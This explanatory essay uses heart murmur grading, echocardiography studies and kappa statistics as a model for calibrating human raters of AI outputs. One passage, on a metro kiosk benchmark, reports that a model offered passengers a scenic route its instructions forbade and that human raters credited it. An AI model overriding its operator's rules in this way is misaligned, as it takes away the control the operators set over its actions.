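# Heart murmur grading as a model for calibrating human raters of AI outputs

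## How doctors grade heart murmurs, and how people grade AI outputs

Doctors routinely grade heart murmurs during physical examinations. A doctor listens to the heart through a stethoscope (auscultation) and, if there is an extra sound between or over the normal heart sounds, grades its loudness from 1 to 6. The grade is one person's judgement of a noise. An ultrasound scan called echocardiography, or echo, can check whether a faulty valve caused the noise by showing the valves opening and closing and the blood moving through them.

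People who grade the outputs of AI models make similar judgements. They read an answer, a summary or a piece of code and record how good it is, and developers use these grades to train and compare models. Often nobody checks the grades against anything. Murmur grading is therefore a possible model for calibrating these raters, which means bringing their grades, thresholds or stated confidence into line with an outside check.

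### The sound and the valves

A healthy heartbeat makes two sounds, "lub-dub". The first comes at the start of systole, when the heart contracts, and is mostly the mitral valve closing. The second comes at the start of diastole, when the heart relaxes and refills, as the aortic and pulmonary valves close. A murmur lasts longer than either sound, and Gupta and Shea, in *Cardiac Auscultation*, attribute it to turbulent blood flow. The textbook *Clinical Methods* (edited by Walker, Hall and Hurst, 1990) compares the mechanism to a boulder in a fast stream. The water splits around the boulder and sheds small eddies, and the noise comes from water rushing in to fill the wakes behind them. A damaged valve can disturb blood flow in the same way, and so can the ordinary bumps and ridges of a healthy heart if the blood moves fast enough, as it does in fever, anaemia or pregnancy. Doctors call a murmur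 innocent when there is no significant valve disease behind it.

Doctors learn a good deal from a murmur's timing. A systolic murmur occurs between the first and second heart sounds and may be innocent. Gupta and Shea regard diastolic murmurs, which occur between the second sound and the next beat, as always abnormal.

Valves go wrong in two main ways, as Harvard Health Publishing's *Heart valve problems* sets out. In stenosis the opening is too narrow, and in regurgitation the valve does not close properly and leaks. Three faults matter for what follows, all on the left side of the heart, which pumps blood to the body. The American Heart Association's *Auscultation Guide* (2026) pairs each with a typical sound:

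- Aortic stenosis narrows the exit from the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, into the aorta. Blood forces its way through as the heart contracts, so the murmur is systolic. It swells and then fades, and it is clearest at the upper right edge of the breastbone.
- Aortic regurgitation is a leak in the same valve. Blood falls back into the ventricle as the heart relaxes, which makes a high-pitched blowing sound early in diastole.
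- Mitral regurgitation is a leak in the valve between the left ventricle and the chamber that fills it, the left atrium. Blood escapes backwards throughout the contraction, and the murmur fills the whole of systole.

Loudness is a poor guide to how bad a leak is, because a serious leak can be quieter than a trivial one. Gupta and Shea note that regurgitant murmurs tend to be louder when a small volume of blood escapes at high speed, and softer when a large volume escapes. Doctors grade the sound on the six-grade scale and have to infer the state of the valve from it.

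### Levine's six grades

The scale came out of a long argument about what murmurs mean. *Samuel A. Levine and the history of grading systolic murmurs* (Silverman and Wooley, 2008) traces the argument back to the French physician Laennec, who first described murmurs in 1819. By the late nineteenth century, many physicians took a systolic murmur as a sign of "organic" disease, a structural fault in the heart, while others believed that such murmurs were often "functional", with no structural fault. A patient's prospects could depend on which view their physician held.

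In 1933 Freeman and Samuel Levine, a cardiologist in Boston, reported on 1,000 patients whom they classed as "noncardiac", and graded every systolic murmur they heard. About a fifth of the patients had a murmur of grade 1 or 2. Many of these people had high blood pressure, a fever, a fast heartbeat or anaemia, and the murmur often disappeared once doctors controlled the cause, so Freeman and Levine judged these murmurs functional. Only 19 patients had a murmur of grade 3 or 4, and all of them turned out to have organic heart disease or anaemia.

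That result made the grades useful, because doctors could treat a faint murmur as common and usually harmless, and look for the cause of a louder one. But 19 patients are weak evidence for a rule. If one loud murmur in ten were innocent, a sample of 19 would still include no innocent ones about one time in seven. Anaemia is also not a valve fault. Freeman and Levine cautioned that a loud murmur did not necessarily mean serious heart disease, and they had no ultrasound to check.

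Teachers have since changed the grades. *Samuel A. Levine*, on the medical education site LITFL, reproduces Levine's own text and summarizes his six grades. The table below compares that summary with the version in a current clinical reference, MSD Manuals' *Systolic Heart Murmur Intensity*. The newer version relies on the thrill, a buzzing that can be felt with a hand on the chest.

| Grade | Levine's scale (LITFL) | Current teaching (MSD Manuals) |
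|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faint; audible only after a few seconds | Barely audible |
| 2 | Faint, but audible immediately | Soft but easy to hear |
| 3 | Moderately loud | Loud, without a thrill |
| 4 | Loud | Loud, with a thrill |
| 5 | Very loud; audible with only the edge of the stethoscope on the skin | Loud; audible with minimal contact |
| 6 | Loudest possible; audible with the stethoscope just off the chest | Loud; audible with no contact |

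In both versions, a second doctor can check a grade 5 or 6 by lifting the stethoscope off the chest and finding out whether the sound is still there. The versions differ at grade 4. Levine required only a loud murmur, and LITFL, citing Silverman's history, notes that his grade 4 does not require a thrill, although students commonly learn that it does. *Clinical Methods* takes an intermediate position, saying that murmurs of grade 4 or higher generally come with a thrill. A sign that usually accompanied the grade seems to have become a requirement for it. As a result, two careful doctors can hear the same loud murmur, feel no thrill, and give it different grades, one a 3 and the other a 4, each following the scale as they learned it.

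The lower grades have less definite tests than the higher ones, although doctors need them more often because most murmurs are faint. Levine did give grade 1 a rough test, that the murmur emerges only after a few seconds of listening, but doctors often overlook it and give grade 1 to any soft murmur. Teaching material from Thomas Jefferson University calls the distinction between grades 2 and 3 "both arbitrary and subjective", which is a problem because Freeman and Levine's result depended on that distinction.

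Levine wrote that physicians who had worked with him for a short time "will differ by no more than one gradation", and that in most cases they agreed completely. He gave no figures, and these colleagues had learned the scale from him. Andersen, Davidsen and colleagues (2023), in *Interrater and intrarater agreement on heart murmurs*, later measured agreement among Norwegian and Dutch listeners using kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Even perfect agreement in Levine's group would have shown only that its members used the grades in the same way. It would not have shown whether a grade 3 murmur meant a diseased valve, which nobody in 1933 could check by looking inside a living heart.

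### From the stethoscope to the scan

Doctors can now see the heart with an echocardiogram. *Correlation between Murmurs and Echocardiographic Findings* (2023) reports that murmurs are a common reason for referring patients for one at most general cardiology clinics in Europe. Gupta and Shea consider the scan necessary to confirm the diagnosis and determine how severe the fault is.

After hearing a murmur, a doctor usually decides whether to refer the patient for an echo, and some patients then see a specialist. In England, NICE, the public body that writes guidelines for the National Health Service, asks doctors to consider an echo for an adult with a murmur and no other signs or symptoms if they suspect valve disease because of the nature of the murmur, the family history, the patient's age (especially over 75) or the medical history. If the patient also has symptoms such as breathlessness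 or angina, physical signs such as swollen ankles, or an abnormal electrocardiogram, doctors should offer an echo rather than just consider it. Someone with a systolic murmur who faints on exertion should have a specialist assessment within two weeks. NICE recommends offering a specialist referral to anyone whose echo shows moderate or severe valve disease, and notes that mild disease is common and rarely becomes clinically significant.

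The grade is only one part of "the nature of the murmur", along with timing and character, and the doctor weighs it with everything else known about the patient. This path to a scan begins when somebody hears a murmur, so it excludes patients with a silent leak or a murmur the doctor missed, though symptoms may bring them to a scan another way. Clinic records are therefore a poor guide to how often listeners miss disease.

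### The Tromsø recordings

Better evidence comes from a study that scans people whether or not anyone has heard a murmur. *Heart murmurs in the general population* (Davidsen, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such study of auscultation in a general population. It was part of a health survey in 2015 and 2016 in Tromsø, a municipality in northern Norway. The organisers invited all 32,591 residents aged 40 or over, and 65% came. For the heart examinations, the researchers took a random sample of participants, weighted towards those over 60, and added a group who had had an echo in the previous round of the survey.

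Staff recorded each participant's heart sounds for ten seconds at each of four places on the chest: right and left of the breastbone in the second gap between the ribs, left of the breastbone in the fourth gap, and below the middle of the left collarbone in the fifth gap. They used an ordinary stethoscope with its tube cut short and a microphone fitted inside. Participants sat in a chair and breathed normally. On the same day, an experienced technician scanned each participant's heart, and a physician read the scan.

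Three general practitioners and a cardiologist listened to the recordings later. They first classified the same 400 recordings separately, marking each as normal, a systolic murmur, a diastolic murmur or too noisy to tell, and then resolved every disagreement through discussion. After this practice round, two of the general practitioners, Davidsen and Andersen, classified the remaining recordings without knowing the echo results. When they disagreed, they met with the third general practitioner, and if the three still couldn't agree, the cardiologist decided. A participant counted as having a murmur if the doctors agreed on one at any of the four sites. Each murmur received a grade from 1 to 6, and the researchers called murmurs of grade 3 or above "distinct".

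Of the 2,131 people who had both a recording and a scan, 49 were excluded because of noise. Among the remaining 2,082, the listeners heard a murmur in 487 and the scans showed significant valve disease in 392, but the two groups overlapped much less than one might hope.

The readers graded stenosis on the echo as absent, mild, moderate or severe, and added a "trace" category for regurgitation, so "significant" needs a definition. Davidsen and colleagues counted aortic stenosis from mild upwards, but aortic and mitral regurgitation only from moderate upwards, citing guidelines that call for follow-up at those levels. By that rule, 45 people had aortic stenosis, 148 had aortic regurgitation and 286 had mitral regurgitation, and some had more than one. A different cut-off would have produced a different set of true cases from the same scans.

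The study's design limits what it can show about ordinary general practice. Listeners cannot feel a thrill through a recording, so the study could not use the full Levine scale, and its grades above 3 reflect only loudness. The listeners also could not move the stethoscope slightly or ask a participant to lean forward to get a better sound. By the end, the two main listeners had rated more than 8,000 recordings, which is more practice than the average general practitioner has, as Davidsen and colleagues acknowledge.

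The published accounts also differ on how the listeners used spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's pitch over time. Waaler, Melbye and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm for predicting valvular heart disease from heart sounds*, used the same recordings to train a murmur-detecting program, and several people worked on both papers. They write that the listeners watched spectrograms while classifying. Davidsen and colleagues write that the listeners did not use them systematically, and turned to them mainly to find the start of systole or to settle doubtful cases. If the first account is more accurate, the listeners had visual help, and the results may overstate what doctors can do with a stethoscope alone.

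The two teams also derived different labels from the same two listeners. Davidsen and colleagues used the verdict from the consensus meetings, while Waaler and colleagues ignored the meetings and averaged the two listeners' grades. Suppose one listener gave a recording a 2 and the other heard nothing. Averaging preserves the disagreement as a weak grade of 1, but in a meeting the listeners have to settle on murmur or no murmur. Anyone who collects ratings from more than one person, including ratings of AI models, faces the same choice.

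### Three ways to grade an AI output

Suppose a user asks a model for a short program that sorts customer records by date. Developers have three common ways to have a person grade the result.

Developers can show a rater two programs and ask which is better. Most people find this easier than giving a score, and it needs no scale. Developers often convert these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each option a strength *s* and puts the chance that A beats B at 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). Equal strengths give 50%, and a lead of one unit gives about 73%. The scores are purely relative, so a broken program can still win if the other is broken too.

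Scoring on a rubric, a written set of criteria with a scale for each, grades each output separately. The rater might score the program from 1 to 5 on correctness, readability and how well it follows the request. This method is the most similar to the Levine scale, and it has the same trouble with boundaries between grades. A second rater can test whether the program crashes when a date is missing, just as a second doctor can check whether a murmur is still audible with the stethoscope lifted off the chest. But the line between "fairly clear" and "clear" is more a matter of judgment, like the line between grades 2 and 3.

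The simplest form is pass or fail, based on whether the program does the job. It corresponds to "murmur" or "no murmur". The grade depends on how strong the evidence must be before a rater says yes, but it doesn't show that threshold. A strict rater and a lenient one may notice the same flaws and still give different grades.

Developers use raters' comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the main model to score well on those predictions. They use rubric scores and pass rates to compare versions and to help decide whether one is ready for release. They also use human grades to check automated judges, the models that now do much of the grading. A doctor who over-grades murmurs sends some patients for needless scans, but a consistent bias among raters can affect how a model behaves for everyone who uses it.

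A developer can check the sorting program with a test suite, a set of inputs with known correct results, much as a doctor can check a murmur with an echocardiogram. A check that the scorer treats as the truth is called a reference standard.

### Scoring a rater against the check

Comparing each verdict with a check gives four possible outcomes, which fit in a two-by-two table. In an invented example, a rater reads 200 programs and fails the ones that look faulty. The test suite then shows that 40 of the 200 are faulty.

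| | Faulty by the tests | Sound by the tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater fails it | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Rater passes it | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Prevalence is the share of all programs that truly have the fault, 40 of 200, or 20%. Sensitivity is the share of faulty programs that the rater caught, 30 of 40, or 75%. Specificity is the share of sound programs that the rater cleared, 140 of 160, or 87.5%. The table for murmurs has the same layout, with "murmur heard" and "no murmur heard" down the side and the echo result across the top.

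Sensitivity and specificity measure how often the rater is right about programs known to be faulty or sound. Someone who has a verdict usually wants to know how likely it is to be correct, which the predictive values measure. The positive predictive value is the share of programs the rater failed that are faulty, 30 of 50, or 60%. The negative predictive value is the share of programs the rater passed that are sound, 140 of 150, or about 93%.

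Predictive values depend heavily on prevalence:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose the model improves and only 8 of the next 200 programs are faulty. A rater with unchanged sensitivity and specificity catches 6 of the 8 and wrongly fails 24 of the 192 sound ones. The positive predictive value drops from 60% to 20%, although the rater is as good as before. Overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is also misleading, because the rater scores 87% on this second batch while someone who passed every program unread would score 96%.

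A rubric score fits into the table once somebody picks a cut-off, as Davidsen and colleagues did when they called murmurs of grade 3 and above distinct. Raising the cut-off never increases sensitivity or decreases specificity. When a rater compares pairs that each contain one sound program and one faulty one, the share of pairs in which the rater picks the sound one measures discrimination, the ability to tell the two kinds apart. It doesn't measure the rater's threshold, because choosing between two programs doesn't require one.

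AI researchers already use the arithmetic of diagnostic testing, which works as well for code as for hearts. It is much less clear which other parts of the doctors' routine transfer. In Tromsø, doctors practised together on shared cases and gave their verdicts before seeing the answer, and those verdicts were then compared with a scan of every participant. For a model's answer, the check may be a test suite, another person's opinion or nothing at all. Nobody appears to have published a trial that puts raters of AI outputs through the same protocol, so the analogy still needs testing.

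## How far raters agree, and what raises agreement

Having two raters grade the same cases separately can reveal errors without a scan or a test suite. If they answer a yes-or-no question differently, at least one of them is wrong. Researchers have long used this check on doctors who listen for murmurs, and now use it on people who grade AI outputs.

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which both raters give the same verdict. Some of that agreement is luck. Suppose two doctors don't listen at all, and each says "no murmur" to nine patients in ten, chosen at random. They will still agree on 82% of patients, because both say no 81% of the time and both say yes 1% of the time. Cohen's kappa takes out the agreement that luck would produce:

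kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement the two raters would reach by chance if each gave every verdict as often as they actually did but assigned the verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and 0.5 means halfway between chance and perfect.

### Kappa on 700 schoolchildren

*Cardiac Auscultatory Skills of Academic Family Physicians* (Discigil, Aydogdu and colleagues, 2010) gives a full table of verdicts, so readers can follow the calculation. Each of 715 primary school children in Aydin, Turkey, saw one of three family physicians and later a paediatric cardiologist, who did not know the first doctor's verdict. The doctors classed each heart as normal, as having an innocent murmur, or as having a "pathologic" murmur, meaning one that suggests a structural fault. The table covers 700 of the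 children, because one of the two doctors could not decide on the other 15.

| Family physician | Cardiologist: normal | Cardiologist: innocent | Cardiologist: pathologic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 383 | 36 | 0 | 419 |
| Innocent | 32 | 191 | 5 | 228 |
| Pathologic | 8 | 26 | 19 | 53 |
| Total | 423 | 253 | 24 | 700 |

The doctors agreed on 383 + 191 + 19 = 593 children, or 84.7%. Chance agreement is calculated by multiplying, for each verdict, the share of children to whom the family physicians gave it by the share to whom the cardiologist gave it, then adding the results. The results are 0.362 for normal, 0.118 for innocent and 0.003 for pathologic, for a total of 0.482. Kappa is (0.847 − 0.482) / (1 − 0.482), or 0.70. Discigil and colleagues published a slightly lower figure, 0.679, which matches the formula's result for all 715 children with "cannot decide" as a fourth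 verdict.

### Why kappa falls when one verdict is rare

Kappa for the same 700 children is quite different if the three verdicts, "normal", "innocent" and "pathologic", are merged into two. If "innocent" is merged with "pathologic", kappa measures agreement on whether there is any murmur, and if it is merged with "normal", kappa measures agreement on whether the child may have a diseased heart.

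| Question | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, innocent or pathologic? | 85% | 48% | 0.70 |
| Any murmur? | 89% | 52% | 0.77 |
| Pathologic murmur? | 94% | 90% | 0.47 |

The doctors agreed most often about pathologic murmurs, but that question has the lowest kappa. The cause is prevalence. Both doctors thought that nearly all the children had no pathologic murmur, so random verdicts with the same totals would match 90% of the time. Agreement could therefore exceed chance by only about 10 percentage points, and it did so by about 5. On the question of any murmur, agreement could exceed chance by 48 points and did so by 37.

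The 94% agreement is not a reason to dismiss kappa, because it comes mostly from children whom neither doctor thought ill. The doctors agreed on only 19 of the 58 children in whom at least one of them reported a pathologic murmur. It is useful to report agreement separately for each verdict, by doubling the number of cases in which both raters gave it and dividing by the sum of their two totals. This gives 38 / 77, or 49%, for "pathologic" and 97% for everything else.

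In Discigil and colleagues' study, the cardiologist upheld 91% of the family physicians' "normal" verdicts and 84% of their "innocent" ones, but only 35% (19 of 54) of their "pathologic" ones. Part of that low figure follows from the totals, because the cardiologist called only 25 children pathologic and so could have upheld at most 25 of the 54 verdicts. The family physicians had flagged 19 of those 25 children as pathologic and had called none of them normal. They seem to have needed less evidence than the cardiologist to suspect disease, which Discigil and colleagues attribute to caution.

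Disagreement between two raters does not show which one is wrong. In five children, the family physician heard an innocent murmur but the cardiologist suspected disease. Echocardiography found nothing wrong with any of them.

### Thirty-four listeners, forty recordings

Andersen and colleagues suggest that murmurs may be easier to recognise in children than in adults. They cite an earlier study in which four raters listened to recordings from 47 children and agreed with a kappa of 0.81. Their own study used recordings from adults and far more raters than earlier work: 17 general practitioners, 9 cardiologists and 8 final-year medical students, from Norway and the Netherlands.

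The researchers drew 40 recordings from the Tromsø survey, aiming for an even mix of murmurs and normal hearts. The sample had 19 normal recordings, 8 faint systolic murmurs, 9 distinct systolic murmurs and 4 diastolic murmurs. In groups of three or four, the raters listened through headphones and classified all 40 without talking to each other. After a break of five to ten minutes, they classified the same recordings again in a different order. The second round let the researchers measure intrarater agreement (how often a rater gives the same verdict twice) as well as interrater agreement (how often different raters match). The figures below are kappas for agreement on whether there was any murmur.

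| Group | Same rater, two passes: median (range) | Raters with each other (95% interval) | Raters with the consensus label: median |
|---|---|---|---|
| General practitioners | 0.65 (0.09–0.86) | 0.46 (0.34–0.59) | 0.65 |
| Cardiologists | 0.69 (0.43–0.80) | 0.58 (0.48–0.68) | 0.69 |
| Medical students | 0.61 (0.41–0.85) | 0.47 (0.32–0.61) | 0.51 |

When raters heard the same recordings again within the hour, they repeated their earlier verdict for 83% of them on average, and the median intrarater kappa across all raters was 0.64. One general practitioner had a kappa of 0.09, barely better than chance.

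Because the recordings are split evenly between the two classes, prevalence doesn't distort these numbers much. Chance agreement is about 50%, and kappa is roughly twice the proportion of agreement minus one, so 83% agreement gives a kappa of 0.66. Ordinary patients are not evenly split, and the Tromsø listeners heard a murmur in fewer than a quarter of participants. The same raters could therefore get a different kappa in a clinic without any change in skill.

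Comparing the first two columns gives some idea of why raters disagree. If lapses of attention were the only cause, two doctors with the same standards would agree with each other about as often as each agrees with their own earlier rating. Cardiologists came fairly close to this, scoring 0.58 for agreement with each other and 0.69 for agreement with themselves. The gap was wider for general practitioners, at 0.46 and 0.65, which suggests that they also differed in what they counted as a murmur. The comparison is rough because one figure is a median and the other is a single kappa for the whole group, and some raters may have remembered a recording from the first pass.

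The last column shows how well raters matched a consensus label, which the four Tromsø doctors had settled by ear without the echo results. A rater who matched it perfectly heard what four experienced doctors heard, but did not necessarily detect a diseased valve, which the study did not measure. The panel was not entirely consistent either. When it reviewed the final 40 recordings again, it changed one label from normal to faint murmur and another from faint to distinct murmur.

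Raters who were consistent with themselves also tended to agree with the panel, with a correlation of 0.61 (95% interval 0.33 to 0.79). Anyone who manages raters can use this by repeating cases within a batch, which takes little effort and requires no answer key. Repeated cases will expose a rater who is close to guessing, but not one who misunderstands the task the same way every time.

Andersen and colleagues also looked at what predicted a match with the panel when raters chose between normal, systolic and diastolic. The odds of a match were 2.41 times as high for distinct murmurs as for faint ones. At that ratio, a rater who matched the panel on 70% of faint murmurs would match it on about 85% of distinct ones. The odds were also 2.19 times as high for raters with more than five years of practice, and 2.53 times as high for cardiologists as for students. The effect of experience may be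 partly generational, since older doctors could have had more thorough training in auscultation at medical school.

Still, job title was a poor predictor of how often an individual agreed with the panel. On this three-way choice, the cardiologists matched the panel 81% of the time on average and the general practitioners 75%, but individual general practitioners ranged from 45% to 95%. The best general practitioner did slightly better than the best cardiologist.

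Agreement seems to be lower at the bedside than on recordings. In *Does This Patient Have an Abnormal Systolic Murmur?*, Etchells, Bell and Robb (1997) reviewed earlier studies, most with cardiologists as examiners, and found kappas of 0.30 to 0.48 for detecting a systolic murmur in the clinic. Raters of a recording all hear the same ten seconds of sound, but two doctors at a bedside each place the stethoscope themselves and listen to different heartbeats, perhaps hours apart, so some of their disagreement may come from hearing different things.

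The labels researchers give kappa values don't help much in comparing studies. Etchells and colleagues call kappas of 0.30 to 0.48 "fair". Andersen and colleagues call their median intrarater kappa of 0.64 "moderate" in one place and "fair" in another.

### What holds a loudness scale in place

These figures show much less agreement than Levine described when he claimed that his colleagues never differed by more than one grade. In the same passage, which LITFL reproduces, he says independent observers need only "a very little experience" to describe a murmur in nearly identical terms.

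Levine's easier test explains part of the difference. Two doctors who gave out grades 1, 2 and 3 at random would be within one grade of each other seven times in nine. Most of the murmurs in Freeman and Levine's 1,000 patients were grade 1 or 2, and doctors who use only those two grades cannot differ by more than one. Levine was also describing agreement on a murmur's grade, while the modern kappas mostly measure agreement on whether there was a murmur at all. But he may have been right about his own group, who could ask him when they were unsure what he meant by a 3.

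Listeners without that teacher need anchors, outside signs that fix a point on the scale. Levine's 1933 text gives them only for the lowest and highest grades. Grade 1 is the faintest murmur that a careful listener can hear, and grade 6 is so loud that a doctor can hear it with the naked ear held away from the chest. He described the four grades between them only as slight, moderate, loud and very loud. The physical signs that doctors now learn fix the upper grades much better.

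Those signs are lost on a recording, so Andersen and colleagues sorted murmurs only into faint and distinct. This was sensible, but it put their one dividing line between grades 2 and 3, which no physical sign has ever separated on the scale. The panel moved one of its own recordings across that line on the final pass.

In 2005 Keren and colleagues tried grading murmurs against a different kind of anchor, the patient's own heart sounds. The study notes in kitabonlen's *Intensity and Grade Heart Murmurs* describe a scale of this type, in which a grade 1 murmur is softer than the first and second heart sounds, a grade 2 is about as loud, and a grade 3 is louder. The older scale leaves these grades vague. A listener can make the comparison on a recording as well as at the bedside, because turning up the volume makes the murmur and the heart sounds louder together. A thick chest wall should likewise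 muffle both.

However, the anchor's own loudness can vary between patients. Etchells and colleagues list a quiet second heart sound among the most useful signs of aortic stenosis. In a patient with that sign, a murmur will seem louder than the same murmur in someone with a normal second sound, so its grade will partly reflect the state of the valve. That could help a doctor looking for stenosis, but it makes the grade a less pure measure of loudness.

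Raters can also use past cases as anchors, as the Tromsø listeners did in their practice round. According to Waaler and colleagues, the two main annotators continued to discuss their disagreements periodically throughout the work, presumably to stop their standards from drifting apart. They reached a kappa of 0.717 with each other, well above the 0.46 among the general practitioners in Andersen and colleagues' study, although the two groups heard different mixes of recordings. Nobody in those discussions knew the echo results, so the discussions could help the doctors agree but could not show them whether they were right.

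### A transit kiosk

People who grade AI outputs face the same difficulties. *MetroLLM-Bench* (Hendriks, 2026) tests language models as the software for a metro ticket kiosk, which has to find routes, quote fares and handle closures. An automated judge scored the parts that plain code couldn't. To check its scoring, Hendriks and a second annotator separately graded 100 answers, scoring each answer on one rubric as 0, 1 or 2. The second annotator never saw the automated scores, and Hendriks saw each one only after choosing a rating.

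The two people gave the same score to 76 of the 100 answers, but their weighted kappa was only 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.46. Hendriks used the version of weighted kappa in which the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of the difference between the scores, so a 0 against a 2 counts four times as much as a 1 against a 2. Weighted kappa was 0.53 between the automated judge and Hendriks, but only 0.02 between the judge and the second annotator.

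Hendriks attributes the low figures to the prevalence of the top score. Of the 100 answers, the second annotator gave the top score to 89 and Hendriks gave it to 78, so they would be expected to agree on the top score for about 69 answers by chance alone. Hendriks also reports Gwet's AC2, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when one score dominates. The AC2 for the two annotators was 0.89.

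But Gwet's statistic can overstate agreement as much as kappa can understate it. Its unweighted form gives 0.94 for the pathologic murmurs in Aydin, where kappa gives 0.47 and the doctors agreed on only a third of the children that either of them flagged. The published totals for the kiosk show a similar problem. The second annotator marked down 11 answers and Hendriks marked down 22. Given 76 identical scores, they must have both marked down between 5 and 9 answers, out of 24 to 28 that at least one of them marked down. Even at the highest possible overlap, most of these answers were marked down by only one person. Prevalence does lower the kappa, but the low overlap is still a reason to worry if the raters are meant to find bad answers.

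Some of the separate rubrics gave more encouraging results. On four of the seven, nearly every answer received full marks, so kappa is not very informative. Two rubrics with more evenly spread scores had weighted kappas of 0.69 and 0.68. One assessed whether the model acknowledged the relevant policy, and the other whether it kept to its assigned job. These figures are rough because each rubric had only 14 or 15 answers.

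Agreement on the safety rubric was only 0.20, partly because the automated judge and the two human raters applied different definitions of "safety". In three cases, a model offered a passenger a scenic route although its instructions forbade this. The judge marked it down for breaking the rule, while both human raters gave it credit because the route was valid and led where the passenger wanted to go. More careful reading would not have resolved these disagreements.

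### Legal answers and a missing grade

*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher agreement. Two annotators with legal training, given reference answers, graded 120 AI answers to legal questions for correctness on a scale from 1 to 5. The weighted kappa between the two was 0.979.

The cases made agreement much easier. An automated judge had given 99 of the 120 answers either a 1 or a 5. For yes-or-no questions, the rubric gives a matching conclusion a 5 and anything else a 1, so raters who can look up the conclusion have little to disagree about. Both annotators were also collaborators on the project, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the two may have shared expectations.

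The middle of the scale worked less well. The automated judge gave nine answers a 4, and both annotators gave all nine a 5. Under the rubric, a 5 requires sound reasoning and correct citations, while a 4 allows "minor reasoning gaps or one weak citation". The rubric doesn't define how small a gap must be to be ignored, so the annotators seem to have ignored gaps that the judge penalised. Because the annotators agreed with each other, measuring only their agreement would not have revealed that they hardly used one of the five grades.

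The problem hardly lowers weighted kappa either. Confusing a 4 with a 5 carries one-sixteenth of the penalty for confusing a 1 with a 5, and the annotators' agreement with the judge still came to 0.845. Merging the top two grades raises exact agreement with the judge from about 78% to 86%, and it changes no pass or fail decision because a 4 already counted as a pass. If raters can't tell two grades apart and no decision depends on the difference, there is little reason to keep both.

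### Two people and two frontier models

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) is at the other extreme. Mao had AI systems propose astronomy research questions from older papers, then checked whether later papers had taken up those questions. Raters read the abstracts of later papers and labeled each question as answered, partially addressed, posed but still open, or not addressed. The human raters were Mao, who is not an expert in the field, and a professional annotation team.

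On 90 questions, the two human raters had a kappa of 0.17. Two frontier models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the same label to 67 of the 90, for a kappa of 0.60. This higher agreement doesn't show that the models are the better raters, because each model's kappa was only 0.21 with the professional team and 0.02 with Mao. The models interpreted the labels in a way that neither human rater did. As Mao points out, a developer who had measured only agreement between the models would have reported a kappa more than three times the human raters' kappa.

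Models can also agree because they rarely use the same label. Two older ones, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, had an even higher kappa, 0.71, but they used "answered", one of the four labels, only two and four times in 90, compared with 25 times for GPT-4.1. The legal annotators had similarly stopped using a grade.

The agreement figure of 0.17 for human raters comes from a single pair, one of them a novice, and two astronomers might have agreed more closely. Mao used "not addressed" for 9 questions and the professional team used it for 24, so they may have differed mainly in how sceptical they were. Mao still attributes the disagreement to the labels. A question counts as "answered" when later evidence "substantially answers" it, and each reader has to decide what is substantial.

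An experiment on the automated judge supports this explanation. When Mao reran GPT-4.1 with identical instructions, it agreed with its own earlier labels at a kappa above 0.9. Mao then replaced the label names with neutral codes but left their definitions unchanged. Kappa dropped to 0.57, and the model never used the code for "posed but still open". The model's labels had depended partly on what a word like "answered" suggests, not only on its written definition. Human raters may well do the same, like the doctors who gave grade 1 to any soft murmur regardless of Levine's test for that grade.

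### Criteria that a rater can check

Agreement in these studies tends to be higher when raters can settle a doubtful case by looking at something. The clearest example is another task from Qian and colleagues, in which their two legal annotators read 148 claims from AI answers, each beside the passage it cited, and labelled each claim as supported, partly supported, unsupported or cited to the wrong source. They chose the same label for 88.5% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.846. Prevalence can't explain much of this agreement, because the researchers had picked equal numbers of claims from each of the four classes their software had assigned, and chance agreement was only about 25%.

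None of these studies compared two groups of raters on the same cases, one with checkable criteria and one without, so the evidence is only suggestive. Qian and colleagues' annotators knew the law and the project, whereas Mao is a self-described non-expert reading astronomy. Claims beside a cited passage may also be easier to judge than the progress of a scientific field. Longer instructions alone are clearly not enough, because Mao's raters already had an ordered procedure and worked examples. For the next version, Mao proposes fewer labels, with conditions raters can check, and wants to measure the kappa between people before scoring any automated judge against them.

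For the kiosk, a checkable version of the safety rubric might have raters record whether the model offered a route that its instructions forbade. They would probably agree on that nearly every time. But this version would settle their difference of opinion simply by putting the rules first. If the developer cares more about getting passengers to their destination, the ratings would be reliable but would measure the wrong thing.

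A criterion can also be so easy to check that it fails to measure what matters. Qian and colleagues run an automatic test of whether every citation in an answer leads to a passage the system retrieved. The test gives the same result every time, which no human rater could match. One of their sample answers cites clause 9 of a marketing contract for the claim that the contract does not address who owns the intellectual property. The citation leads to a real clause, but that clause is about sharing revenue.

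## Why agreement is not accuracy

Two raters who give the same verdict may both be right, or they may have made the same mistake. Only an outside check can show which. The Tromsø survey had two main listeners and compared their verdicts with scans, so it shows both how well the raters agreed and how often they were right about the valves.

### What the scans showed

Davidsen and colleagues compared the listeners' final verdicts with the echo results for 2,082 people.

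| | Significant valve disease on echo | No significant disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murmur heard | 139 | 348 | 487 |
| No murmur heard | 253 | 1,342 | 1,595 |
| Total | 392 | 1,690 | 2,082 |

The listeners heard a murmur in 139 of the 392 people with disease, a sensitivity of 35.5%, and heard none in 1,342 of the 1,690 people without it, a specificity of 79.4%. Hearing a murmur raised the chance of disease only from 19% to 28.5%, and hearing none lowered it to 16%. The listeners' judgments matched the scan for 71% of people. Labelling all 2,082 people healthy would have matched it for 81%.

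These totals combine three faults that the listeners detected very unevenly.

| Fault | People with it | Murmur heard in people with the fault (95% interval) | Murmur heard in people without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aortic stenosis | 45 | 100% (92–100) | 22% |
| Aortic regurgitation | 148 | 43% (35–52) | 22% |
| Mitral regurgitation | 286 | 29% (24–35) | 22% |

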